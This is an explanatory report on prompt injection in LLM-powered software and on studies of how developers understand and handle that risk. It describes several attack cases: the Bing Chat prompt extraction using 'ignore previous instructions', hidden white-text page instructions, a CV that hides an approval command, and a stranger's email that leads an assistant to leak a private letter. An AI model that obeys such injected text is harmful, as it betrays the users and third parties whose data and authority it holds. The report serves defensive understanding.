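# Developers' awareness of security risks in LLM-powered software and the disclosure of remaining risks to users

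## Why language models leave a security risk in the software built on them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. A few companies train such models and sell access to them. Many more build the models into their own products, such as customer-service chatbots, tools that sort job applications, and assistants that answer email. A product's LLM component is the part that sends text to an LLM and uses the output. Some of these products are agents, in which the model also chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as email, files or a browser.

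All software built on language models is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text that reaches the model can make it act against the instructions of the developer or the user. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software vulnerabilities, has ranked prompt injection first in every edition of its list for LLM applications since 2023, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on the attack. Developers can make the attack harder and limit the damage, but nobody has found a way to prevent it entirely. Some of the risk therefore passes to users, most of whom cannot see how the software works.

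### How an LLM component puts its text together

The developer of an LLM component writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the program sends to the model with every request. The program adds the user's input and any outside material it fetches for the task, such as a web page or a file. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next, one token at a time. According to Mint's *Why AI systems may never be secure*, the model will answer any text that is a question and try to follow any that is a command.

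Model providers mark where the system prompt ends and other text begins, and they train their models to give the system prompt more weight. But the marks are tokens in the same sequence as the text, and the extra weight is a learned tendency that no separate mechanism enforces.

A small software company might sell other firms an email assistant that reads each message arriving in an employee's inbox, searches older mail for anything a reply needs, and sends the reply from the employee's address without asking first. When a supplier asks about a delivery date, the program sends the model the system prompt, the employee's request to deal with routine questions, and the supplier's message. Anyone who knows the employee's address can therefore get text to the model. If that text misleads the model, the assistant may reveal the employee's private mail or send messages in her name that she has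 never seen. Her colleagues and customers are also at risk, because the mailbox contains their messages and they trust mail from her address.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the misleading text into the software himself. *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Rossi, Michel and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known case from early 2023, when Microsoft released its Bing Chat chatbot. A user told it to ignore its previous instructions and describe the document above, meaning the system prompt. The chatbot's answer included its internal name, Sydney, and the rule that it must not disclose that name. People often call these attacks jailbreaks, particularly when the aim is to make a model produce forbidden content.

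In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that the software fetches, so they need no access to the software itself. Rossi and colleagues describe a harmless demonstration in which a web page contained an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any LLM to reply only in emojis. A chatbot that analysed the page followed the instruction, which was invisible to people viewing it.

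The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on cyber security, gives the example of a recruitment system that asks an LLM to score whether each candidate's CV meets the requirements of a job. One candidate has hidden a sentence in the file telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model complies, it has followed text that it was only meant to assess. The same thing can happen to the email assistant. A stranger sends what looks like an ordinary enquiry, with a line asking for the most recent letter about bank details to be included in the reply. Because the assistant can access the letter and send emails, it could send the letter to the stranger.

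Practitioners worry most about agents that combine private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way for data to leave. *SoK* reports their working assumption that nothing in a model's own behaviour makes such an agent safe. An email assistant like the one in that example has all three by design.

Researchers at Preamble, an AI safety company, found that OpenAI's GPT-3 was vulnerable to the attack and reported the problem privately in May 2022. The attack became widely known that September, when Riley Goodside posted a demonstration on Twitter.

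### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to a database. A shop's website might look up a customer's orders by pasting the name a visitor types into a line of SQL. If the visitor adds a well-chosen fragment of SQL after the name, the command can return everybody's orders, or delete them, because nothing in it marks which characters came from the programmer.

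The remedy is the parameterised query. The program sends the database a command containing a placeholder, and sends the visitor's text separately as the value for that placeholder. The database parses the command before it handles the value, so it treats whatever the visitor types only as a name to look up.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the NCSC in December 2025, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that prompt injection has no remedy equivalent to the one for SQL injection. He notes that in both attacks, an attacker supplies data and the system carries it out as an instruction. The same is true of several other well-known vulnerabilities, including the buffer overflow, in which input spills into parts of a computer's memory that it should not reach. In all of these older cases, though, the machine processes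 instructions and data differently, so engineers can find the boundary between them and enforce it.

An LLM has no built-in separation between instructions and data. David C writes that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can screen for suspicious text, providers can train a model to prefer instructions over anything in the data that resembles one, and a program can label which text is data. Each method tries to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. A filter for known attack phrases also fails because an attacker can rephrase them in endless ways. David C concludes that prompt injection may well never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

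David C also calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. He had noticed that many security professionals with a background in web applications assume the two attacks are alike. Anyone who assumes this will expect a proper fix to exist and may mistake a filter for one. SQL injection dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites whose owners had done little about the risk. Better defaults came only after about a decade of breaches, and David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies put LLMs into most of their applications.

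### The confused deputy

David C proposes a different comparison, with an older idea in computer security called the confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, where Tymshare's engineers had given it permission to write. The company's billing file was in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write to that file, so it let the output overwrite the bills.

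The compiler was a deputy because it acted on behalf of others. It was confused because it held authority from both the customer and the company, and could not specify which it was using when it opened a file. The engineers' first fix let the compiler declare, for each file, whose authority it was using. Hardy preferred a more thorough fix, called capabilities, in which the customer hands over a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The customer therefore cannot direct the compiler to a file that he could not have written to himself. Both fixes depend on the compiler's code writing statistics in one place and debugging output in another, which lets a programmer attach the right authority to each.

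An LLM has no such separate places. The employee's request and the stranger's message pass through the same computation, and when the model outputs a command to send a reply, nothing in the command reliably shows which text caused it. David C therefore calls the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers could fix the compiler, but in his view they can only make the LLM's confusion rarer and less harmful. The residual risk is what remains after all the chosen safeguards are in place. If a system's security cannot tolerate that risk, he writes, the system may not be a good use for an LLM, so his design advice relies mainly on limits in ordinary code.

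The comparison shifts the focus from how an attack is worded to what the software can do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) likewise argues that the attacker in effect borrows the user's authority, so an injection becomes more severe as the authority available at that moment grows. An assistant that could only summarise mail might give the employee a false summary, while one that can send mail can leak her emails.

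*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, for cases in which a legitimate user gets an agent to do something the user has no right to do. For example, an employee might ask for everyone's salaries and receive them because the agent has access to the personnel database. Such cases are closer to Hardy's compiler, which its own customer misused, than to indirect injection, in which the user is the victim.

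### Whether the risk is permanent

The NCSC has become more pessimistic. In 2023, Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Issues Cyber Warning Over AI Chatbots* reported that the centre knew of no "surefire mitigations" yet. By December 2025, the centre thought it quite possible that there would never be any. The news site CyberScoop observed that some independent researchers and even AI companies had been saying much the same.

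Nothing the NCSC published in 2026 appears to soften this. In May it co-wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, and agencies from the United States, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies wrote that agents inherit the vulnerabilities of LLMs. For example, a phishing email could persuade an email-monitoring agent to download malware. They claimed only that controls on input can "partially mitigate" many common risks, and recommended keeping agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. In August the NCSC urged sandboxing (running software in an isolated environment), human oversight and tight access controls for agents, according to Mascellino's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). These measures are for containing an agent that goes wrong. *SoK*, from October, describes broad agreement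 among researchers that prompt injection can in practice be contained but not solved.

Agreement does not prove the claim, and David C's argument for it has a gap. A model without a built-in distinction between instructions and data might still learn one so well that attacks almost never succeed, and measured success rates do vary considerably with the model and the test. But a learned distinction is not guaranteed to hold every time, and an attacker who can send a thousand emails needs only one of them to work.

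Two papers from 2026 try to close the gap with mathematics. *The Defense Trilemma* concerns defences that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. Let f(x) measure how far the model's response to a prompt x strays from acceptable behaviour, and call x safe if f(x) is below a threshold τ. A defence D should leave every safe prompt unchanged, so that D(x) = x, and it should be continuous, so that similar prompts get similar rewrites. Suppose the prompts form a connected space, with no gaps in it, and that some are safe and some are not. Then there is a prompt z on the edge of the safe region with f(z) = τ exactly. There are safe prompts arbitrarily close to z, and D changes none of them. Because D is continuous, it cannot change z either, so z reaches the model unchanged even though it does not count as safe.

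The proof has three limits. The prompt that must get through sits right on the threshold and need not be a flagrant attack. The proof also applies to a continuous version of the problem, whereas real text comes in discrete tokens. Finally, it does not cover defences that refuse some prompts.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues more broadly that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in any model that represents instructions and data in the same way without enforcing a separation between them. It gives three reasons. Nobody can reliably recover where a piece of text came from once the model has converted it into the shared representation. Untrusted text enters the same computation that determines what the model does. And finite training cannot cover the infinitely many ways of wording an attack. The paper likens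 prompt injection to buffer overflows, which engineers brought under control over decades with layers of defence and, eventually, safer programming languages. It calls for models that keep instructions and data in separate channels, to which the impossibility claim would not apply. If someone builds one that works, the NCSC's "may never" could turn out too pessimistic, but a developer choosing a model today cannot plan on that.

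### Who can see the risk and who can change it

Responsibility for an LLM product usually falls to several parties, none of whom has a view of the whole. The model provider trained the LLM. The developer built software on it. The operator is the organisation that puts the software into service, and the end user is the person who works with it. For the email assistant, the division looks roughly like this:

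| Party | In the example | Can usually see | Can usually change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company that trained the LLM | How it trained and tested the model | The model's resistance to attack; which versions stay on sale |
| Developer | The software company that sells the assistant | The system prompt, the code and the assistant's tools, but not the model's training | What text reaches the model, what the output can set in motion, what the product tells its users |
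| Operator | The firm that gives the assistant to its staff | Settings, access rights and whatever logs the developer provides | Which mailboxes the assistant can reach, who monitors it, whether it stays on |
| End user | The employee | Her mail, the assistant's replies and any notice about risk | Her requests, the settings left open to her, and sometimes whether to use the assistant at all |

One party can fill several of these roles. A person who installs the assistant on a private account is both operator and end user, and some model providers sell their own finished products.

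The NCSC warned in 2023 that the model behind an API might change and that existing prompts might then stop working. A developer's test results can therefore go out of date even when the developer's own code stays the same. Operators often decide on access without knowing how the model might fail. The May 2026 guidance gives the example of an email assistant whose permissions are too broad because it can write to any inbox. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* lists what the centre wants an organisation to decide before deploying an agent: who owns the system, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it.

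That guidance is for organisations that design, develop, deploy and operate agents, not for the employee whose mailbox is at risk. The customers who write to her may not even know that an assistant exists. Both she and her customers depend on the developer to understand the risk and either deal with it or warn them. *Agentic AI and Security* quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who writes that most people developing these technologies are, as far as he can tell, "just pretending" the problem isn't there. This is one expert's impression, and it would take a study of developers to confirm it.

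## Finding out what developers know about attacks on models

If Schneier is right, most developers know about the problem and ignore it. They may instead misunderstand it or never have heard of it. There seems to be no survey of LLM application developers about prompt injection, although one may exist outside the research literature. The evidence comes mostly from related groups, such as people who built older kinds of machine learning and developers who answered questions about privacy. One small study from 2026 is more relevant because its participants had built a system that reads customers' email.

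### Studies from before LLM products

Research on attacks against machine-learning models, known as adversarial machine learning, began years before chatbots became popular. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the data a model learns from. In evasion, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. Attackers can also use many queries to copy a model (model stealing), or use queries to find out whether a particular record was in its training data (membership inference). Evasion is the most similar to prompt injection, since in both cases the attacker only has to supply an input.

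For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. A mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works. To reveal these pictures, the interviewers asked each participant to describe a machine-learning project, draw its steps, and add any threats to the drawing. They presented specific attacks only after this, and asked how each might affect the project.

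Many participants mixed up attacks on models with ordinary security threats. One began to reason about evasion but ended up talking about which keys the company used. Another thought "backdoor" meant a malicious software library rather than a hidden trigger that an attacker trains into a model. A third thought an attacker would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure to poison his model, when the attacker could have uploaded bad data as a user.

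Five of the 15 participants did not mention attacks on models until the interviewers asked. Seven doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability, and four considered the matter someone else's responsibility, such as the client's or another team's. Nine believed they already used techniques that worked as defences. Some of these techniques do make attacks harder, but the companies had often adopted them for other reasons. For example, three participants had people checking the model's work, though not to catch attackers.

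The participants were technically educated. Of the 14 who filled in a questionnaire about their background, nine had doctorates and 12 had attended lectures or seminars on machine learning. But a sample of 15 people from small companies is not enough to establish how common each misunderstanding is. Two multinationals that the researchers approached refused to take part after internal risk assessments.

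Several of the same researchers followed up with a larger survey of 139 practitioners in at least 26 countries, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022). Of these practitioners, 82% reported knowledge of machine learning, but only 34.5% reported knowledge of security and 28.7% knowledge of attacks on models. About 17% thought an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months was likely or very likely, and about half thought it unlikely or very unlikely.

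Before naming any attack, the researchers asked respondents for the most pressing security challenges in their daily work. Attacks on models came up 21 times, compared with 35 for ordinary security and 52 for problems with data, such as leaks (one answer could count under several topics). These priorities may have been right, since only 24 respondents had seen anyone circumvent an AI system at work, and only five described something the researchers could recognise as an attack on a model. In some of those cases, it was unclear whether anyone had acted on purpose.

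People's reasons for dismissing an attack show more about their understanding than their ratings do. Eleven thought evasion was irrelevant because an attacker could not reach the data their model processed, and seven doubted that anyone would want to try. Five gave reasons about training data, so they had confused evasion with poisoning. Six others thought evasion mattered but saw it as a fault in the model rather than a security problem. A team that treats evasion as a fault tries to make it rarer, but an attacker will look for the rare input that still works.

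The survey probably overstates awareness, because nine people declined to answer the questionnaire after looking at it. They felt they knew too little, had never come across the subject or thought it irrelevant to their field. However, respondents rated an attack the researchers had invented, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model, as clearly less relevant than the real ones, so they were not simply agreeing that everything was dangerous.

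### Developers who build on other people's models

Most LLM products use a model that another company trained, so their developers are in a different position from many of the people in these earlier studies. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) studied developers who build software on pre-trained models. They analysed interviews with 16 developers, surveyed 86 more people, and compared the results with 874 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did.

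The interviewers asked an open question about "AI safety", which participants took to mean failures in their own products, such as hallucination (confident false output), privacy leaks, bias and unreliable behaviour. Thirteen of the 16 raised harmful, biased or inappropriate output. Only five raised malicious use, which includes jailbreaking a model and stealing its training data. One of the few who thought of attackers straight away said that connecting a model to a pipeline with outside users opens up many vulnerabilities.

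In the survey, however, 87% rated malicious use as very or extremely important. The results differ partly because the interviews measured what came to mind unprompted, while survey respondents rated concerns that were presented to them. They rated all eight concerns highly, with averages between 4.21 and 4.56 on a scale from 1 to 5. A high rating in a survey like this is therefore poor evidence that a developer would have thought of the attack while designing a product.

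Respondents' reported practices differed a little more. On a scale from 1 to 4 for how often they took a measure, respondents averaged 3.24 for repeatedly refining their models and systems to deal with bad model behaviour, and 2.98 for doing so to deal with misuse. The difference is statistically significant but small. Malicious use figured in 27.7% of the incidents in the database, so it is not a marginal problem, although the database depends on what people submit and what the press covers.

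Gao and colleagues describe malicious use in which the attacker is a user of the software. None of the eight concerns they drew from their interviews covers indirect prompt injection, in which the user is the victim. Their study also gives a reason to be careful with the word "safety". If a manager asks a team whether its email assistant is safe, the team may answer truthfully about rude or invented replies without mentioning that strangers can give the assistant instructions.

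For *We are not Future-ready*, Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 AI developers in Europe between June and August 2024 about privacy, which overlaps with security when a model reveals data it shouldn't. Fourteen worked directly on AI systems, and 11 integrated AI features into other software. Participants ranked five categories of privacy risk by urgency, with little agreement. They talked most about how companies store and manage data, models that memorise and leak data, and harmful applications such as deepfakes.

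Most participants knew of the available protections, but few had adopted any beyond a handful of methods such as anonymisation. The researchers also sent them a list of 18 protections and asked them to mark each one "never heard of it", "heard of it", "considered using it" or "used/using it". This scale separates awareness from use, unlike a simple question about concern. The interviews may overstate participants' knowledge, because they received the full interview guide in advance and had time to read up.

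It is less clear what kind of background makes a developer worry about attacks. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports one study with professionals and another with students. In the first, 12 professionals in security or machine learning answered an online survey. Education and work experience in security were each associated with greater concern about attacks on models, but education and work experience in machine learning were not.

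That result is fragile. The researchers calculated how likely a link as strong as the observed one would be if no real link existed, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as significant. The two values for a security background were 0.017 and 0.035, and the two for a machine-learning background were 0.101 and 0.056. The sample was so small that one or two different answers could have changed whether a link counted as significant. The researchers also recruited some participants at a conference for women in cybersecurity. Grosse and colleagues, with a much larger sample, found that knowing about attacks on models made people more concerned about those attacks, and that knowing about machine learning had the same effect for some attacks. Both studies suggest that skill with models does not reliably make people aware of how someone might attack a model.

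### The closest evidence on prompt injection

In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with a small German company whose software resembles the email assistant. The software processes customers' emails and PDF attachments with LLMs and produces market reports tailored to each customer. The researchers applied three published methods for drawing up a threat model, a written account of who might attack a system, how and why. Seven members of the development team then read a report on the results and filled in a survey.

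When asked which threats in the report were most valuable, the team consistently named prompt injection, data poisoning and the disclosure of sensitive information. One member, who had helped build software that feeds strangers' emails to a model, called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". The attack was new to this person, or at least looked different once someone had applied it to the company's own system.

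This is one remark from one team, and three of the paper's authors work at the company. The survey collected opinions of the report and did not test prior knowledge, so it cannot show whether the developer had never heard of prompt injection or had heard of it but never connected it with the product. Developers of agents may also think about consequences more readily than about attackers. In the interview study *The Perils of Agency* (2026), several ranked the sharing of confidential information as the top risk, which identifies a leak but not who might cause it.

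*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed a related group, developers who use AI agents to write code. These agents can ask permission to run commands or change files. Of the 201 respondents, 73% knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Yet even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The 65 respondents who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved actions without close review more often than the others did, for six of the seven types of action. The respondents were using agents, not building products on them, and the incidents they knew of may not have involved prompt injection. Still, these figures give little reason to expect that telling developers about incidents will be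 enough to change what they do.

### Ignorance, misunderstanding and failure to apply

A developer who doesn't address prompt injection may never have heard of it, may misunderstand it, or may understand it but not apply that knowledge to the product they are building. Published studies tend to report all three problems as low awareness, but each needs a different remedy.

The five people who did not mention attacks on models in the interviews by Bieringer and colleagues may have known about them and thought them unimportant, so silence is weak evidence of ignorance. Developers who have never heard of an attack need an explanation and preferably a demonstration. A general security review may not make them aware of it. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried three threat-modelling methods, and prompt injection did not come up when they used the one closest to a traditional checklist. Kakkad and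 colleagues built two exercises in which students attack a machine-learning system, and report that the format interested them. Both exercises demonstrated poisoning, so a team would need a version that demonstrates prompt injection, with a hostile message taking over an assistant.

A misunderstanding is harder to notice, because the developer may use all the right words. A developer who believes that attackers must first break in will tighten passwords and access keys, but the email assistant will still read whatever a stranger sends it. Another developer may be relying on the mistaken comparison with SQL injection. General warnings about the severity of the threat do little for either of them, since they will assume the warning is about the attack they already have in mind. It is more useful to have them follow one hostile email from the inbox into the model's input and out again as a reply.

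Asking people to rate their own knowledge will not reveal who misunderstands attacks on models. Bieringer and colleagues found no connection between how participants rated their knowledge and what they understood. One participant who claimed no knowledge of security or of attacks on models correctly described how someone could copy the company's model by sending it 100,000 images and collecting the results.

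Developers who understand the attack but do not consider it for their own product usually have a reason, sometimes a good one. One respondent to the survey by Grosse and colleagues thought poisoning unlikely because the organisation's training data came from clinical studies it ran itself. The makers of an email assistant do not have that control over its input. More training is unlikely to help developers who already understand the attack. They need to work through it on their own product, and somebody has to be responsible for the result. The team in the German study similarly asked for clear ownership, templates, and a link to the ticketing system where it tracks its work.

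### Six questions for a team

The questions in the table use the email assistant as the example. They are adapted from the questions in these studies and the mistakes the studies found, except for the one about a permanent fix, which comes from the NCSC's warning about SQL injection. Nobody has validated them as a test or checked whether the answers predict how secure a product is.

These questions work best when each person is asked separately, in this order, and before anyone has mentioned prompt injection. Bieringer et al. and Grosse et al. both collected people's own ideas before naming any attack, because people readily agree with a threat that someone has just described to them.

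| Question | Answer that should cause concern | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| How could someone attack this assistant? | Stolen passwords, software bugs or invented facts, and nothing about text that misleads the model | The person has never heard of the attack, or has not connected it with the product |
| What would a stranger need in order to make it send out a private letter? | A login, an access key or a way into the cloud provider's systems | A wrong picture of the attack |
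| Which text reaches the model that neither we nor the user wrote? | "None", or a list that leaves out incoming mail, attachments or older messages | A wrong picture of the product |
| What would fix the problem for good? | A filter, a stricter system prompt or the next version of the model | A wrong picture of the remedy |
| Who would bother to attack our customers this way? | "Nobody", or "we are too small" | The person knows of the attack but does not apply it |
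| Who is responsible for this risk, and what did we last change because of it? | The model provider, the customer or another team; or no change that anyone can name | The team knows of the attack but does not act on it |

One worrying answer may not mean much, especially to the first question, because the developer may simply have been thinking of something else. The follow-up matters more. If a developer has not mentioned hostile emails, the questioner can describe one and ask what the assistant would do with it. A developer who had never heard of the attack will probably be surprised, one who misunderstands it may say that the login page would stop it, and one who already knew about it may say that it has never happened to them. One participant gave Bieringer and colleagues almost this last answer about poisoning, saying that the company let people upload images but that this was not really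 a concern because he had not seen much abuse so far.

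## Why developers rely on the model and put off security work

Developers who know about prompt injection do not always protect their products against it. Interviews with developers of agents suggest that this is only partly because they expect the model to follow its instructions. Many teams write security rules into the prompt and rely on the model to follow them, but some developers said outright that it might not. They put off stronger protection at least as much because of cost, deadlines and unclear responsibility as because of confidence in the model.

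### How the IBM interviews worked

Most of the evidence comes from *The Perils of Agency*, for which Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams. All built agents for end users, most often for customer support, information technology or corporate services. The researchers looked separately at whether developers were aware of a risk, whether they had a motive to deal with it, and whether they were able to.

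Before the interview, each participant chose the three principles that worried them most about their product from a list of eight, such as fairness or "privacy protection and security". They also rated how relevant various risks were, using a published catalogue of risks from AI agents. The interview lasted about an hour and began with recent team discussions of those risks. The participant then ranked five risks by how important they were to address and explained the order. The researchers had picked these five at random from those the participant had rated as relevant. Since people ranked different sets of risks, the explanations are more informative than the rankings.

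The last exercise was a bow-tie analysis, a method that safety-critical industries use to assess risk. The participant put one risk that the team had tried to reduce in the middle of a diagram. On the left they listed its causes and the controls meant to stop each one, and on the right its consequences and the controls meant to limit the damage. For the email assistant, the risk might be that it sends private mail to a stranger. One cause is a hostile message in the inbox, which the team might control by requiring the employee's approval before the assistant writes to a new address. One consequence is that a criminal gets a customer's bank details, in which case the firm could use a log to find out whom to warn. The exercise requires developers to name what they have done about each cause, rather than just say that they take security seriously.

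The researchers counted how many participants raised each theme. If nine people mentioned time pressure, the other 26 may have felt it too without bringing it up.

### Rules that only the model enforces

The developers typically set limits through "agent policies", which are passages in the prompt that state what the agent may and may not do. A policy might say which users can see which data, or what the agent must not share with an outside tool. Conventional software would check a user's permissions in ordinary code, but a rule in an agent policy holds only if the model follows it.

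Eight of the 35 developers named violation of these policies as a risk. One said that "the constraints [to the agent] are not really constraints". The researchers' initial catalogue of risks did not fully cover this problem, so these developers were not just repeating an item from the questionnaire.

Others had more confidence in the model. One participant gave low priority to the risk that an agent invents a tool command or gets its details wrong. The team had used an established method for getting models to reason between actions, and the participant said its agents "don't hallucinate anymore, especially with the larger models". This may be a fair judgment about accidental errors, but a model that rarely invents commands may still carry out one written by an attacker.

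Participants also knew that some of their other safeguards had the same weakness. Fourteen used checks on the agent's work, such as a second model that reviews the first one's output. But 17 worried that controls were inconsistent, often because the controls ran on language models. One said that adding such a check meant "introducing another point of failure".

Developers may also rely on prompts because writing a rule feels like finishing the job. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, studied the instruction files that developers write for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which also has built-in controls such as a setting that blocks a particular command. A developer could use that setting to enforce the rule "Never run npm publish", which forbids a command that releases a software package to the public. No setting can enforce "never put customer secrets in logs", because that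 requires judging what counts as a secret. The two rules look alike in the file, and the developer gets no indication of which one the software will enforce.

Yan collected 481 public files and used an LLM to pick out 870 security-related rules. Two security practitioners independently checked a sample of the LLM's decisions. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had a built-in control that could enforce them without extra code, depending on how closely the control had to match the rule. Yan calls the file a "write-only channel" because, unlike ordinary code, it doesn't fail to compile or fail a test when something is wrong.

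The sample came from a GitHub search that returns at most 1,000 results ranked by relevance, so it may not represent instruction files in general. The method also missed about a third of the security rules in the files that a practitioner read in full. Yan did not ask developers what they believed or check which controls they had switched on, so the study cannot show that anyone mistook a written instruction for an enforced control. It does show how easily a developer could make that mistake, and a system prompt gives just as little feedback. The email assistant's prompt might include both "never send attachments outside the company", which a few lines of code could enforce, and "never reveal anything confidential", which depends on the model's judgment.

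### How a known risk goes unaddressed

Confidence in the system was one of several reasons the IBM developers gave for leaving risks alone. Fourteen participants judged a risk partly by how robust they thought their model, tools and overall design were, and they tended to rank risks lower when they trusted the parts involved. Months of good performance are a reason to trust a system not to make ordinary errors, but a much weaker reason to trust it against attackers. Lyu, Williams and colleagues also found in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) that a provider's update can change how an agent behaves, so a team's trust may be based on an earlier version of the model.

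Engineering effort came up most often, raised by 22 of the 35 IBM developers. Controls on prompts, tools, memory and messages between components add complexity to an already complicated product, and someone has to maintain them as new prompt injections appear. The team can see this work in its schedule but can't see the incidents it prevents, so the work is hard to justify even when everyone agrees that the risk is real.

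Twelve developers said that protection also made the agent perform worse. One said, "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". An email assistant that asks the employee to approve every reply is safer, but there is much less reason to buy it. A team can easily decide to look for a less intrusive control later and leave the assistant without one until then.

Fifteen developers described unclear ownership, which lets a risk persist because everyone can hold someone else responsible. Agents often combine parts from several teams. One participant's agent depended on another team's tool, whose code had introduced a vulnerability. Fixing it was "not a priority for them", so the participant's team had to look for a workaround. Another developer said "I'm the tech guy" and considered regulation somebody else's concern. With the email assistant, the people who write the system prompt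 might assume that the mail connection limits who can receive a reply, while the people who built the connection might expect the customer's administrators to set that limit.

Ten developers said security work competed with other business priorities. One explained that the team had few engineers and "prioritized other functionalities first". Another put off a risk because it was "much longer along the road map, not right now". That risk was apparently one that the catalogue describes as attackers using injection to get past a trust boundary. A team that postpones a risk in this way can release the product without deciding that the risk is acceptable.

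Nine raised time pressure. Deadlines contributed, and products and models also changed faster than teams could evaluate new safeguards and build them in. A team that postpones a safeguard until after launch may have to restart its evaluation with a different model.

Nine participants also said they had little guidance, because agents were too new for their organisations to have settled practices or experienced colleagues to ask. One developer said you had to "learn on your own". Such developers fall back on what they know from older software, which may not help with a model that can treat a customer's email as a command. Even developers who recognise the danger may not know which control to choose or how to tell whether it works. Ten participants had trouble assessing risks, and 13 said mature controls did not yet exist.

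Some developers gave higher priority to risks they did not know how to reduce, rather than dismissing them. One ranked the leaking of proprietary data high because "the way to mitigate that is not fully understood yet". But ranking a risk high in an interview does not mean that a developer has added a safeguard against it. Participants mostly ranked risks by their possible effects on the product, such as spoiling the agent's work (14), putting users off (13) or causing failures once it was in use (12). An attack that has not happened yet has had none of these effects, so developers may put off guarding against it until it happens.

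### What two teams told IBM's testers

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) provides a check on what developers say in interviews. In 2025, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM tried, with permission, to break into two commercial agent products. Afterwards they asked the development teams what security measures had been in place before the tests.

The first product is an agent that helps programmers deal with issues, which are problems reported on GitHub, a website for storing and discussing code. A programmer starts the agent by tagging an issue. The team said that by doing so, users were "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But somebody else may have written the issue, and the programmer cannot foresee what its text will lead the agent to do, so asking it to look at one problem is not a considered approval of everything that might follow.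 By the team's logic, an employee who asks the email assistant to handle routine questions would have approved every message it ever sends.

The testers also found an assumption that the existing cloud infrastructure was secure enough because it had hosted other applications. Those applications had fixed functions, whereas an agent decides on its actions as it runs, partly based on text from outsiders. The monitoring systems looked for suspicious activity but did not flag harmful actions from a trusted internal service.

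The second product was a platform for customers to build their own agents. It had few security restrictions, on the assumption that customers would add safeguards before deploying an agent. The tests found serious weaknesses in both products, despite the internal reviews that commercial software usually goes through.

The teams relied on the user's consent, on older security systems, or on customers to finish the work. These assumptions are more specific than a general belief that models obey. Eykholt and colleagues argue that developers often hand security over to a model through ambiguous prompts, or to end users who cannot fully assess the risks.

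### Whether other companies are different

Both studies come from IBM, and neither represents the company as a whole. The penetration tests covered only two products. Lee and colleagues recruited only developers who had already worked on the risks of their agents, so their participants were probably more aware of those risks than most developers. IBM also had an internal AI ethics board and tools for overseeing AI, although the researchers did not assess how well these covered agents. Awareness may be lower at a small company with no security staff. The reasons for delay could also differ, since a three-person team has fewer disputes about ownership and probably even less time.

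Lyu and colleagues offer some evidence from outside IBM. Between February and May 2026, they interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents at 12 organisations. Participants said teams were sometimes reluctant to add safeguards that might limit performance, even when they recognised the danger. "Everyone knows it is dangerous," one said, but "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed". This remark fits what Schneier says about people pretending the problem isn't there, though it came from only one person. Fifteen of the interviewees worked for large technology companies, so the study also provides little evidence about small ones.

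*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that some teams do not rely on the model. It draws on 20 case studies of agents in use or in pilot trials, and on a survey of practitioners about 86 more. The interviewed teams put output quality and correctness ahead of security, yet six had limited their agents to reading data. Three ran their agents in sandboxes or simulated environments, one put a layer of restricted functions between the agent and the live system, and another gave the agent its user's permissions. These limits do not depend on the model behaving well, although the last team said its agent could still get around permissions when those on different tools or documents conflicted.

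Other findings from the same study suggest that developers also rely partly on prompts to control the model's behavior. Some prompts grew over time as teams added guardrails, exceptions and company policies. About 12% of the surveyed systems had prompts longer than 10,000 tokens, though about half had prompts shorter than 500.

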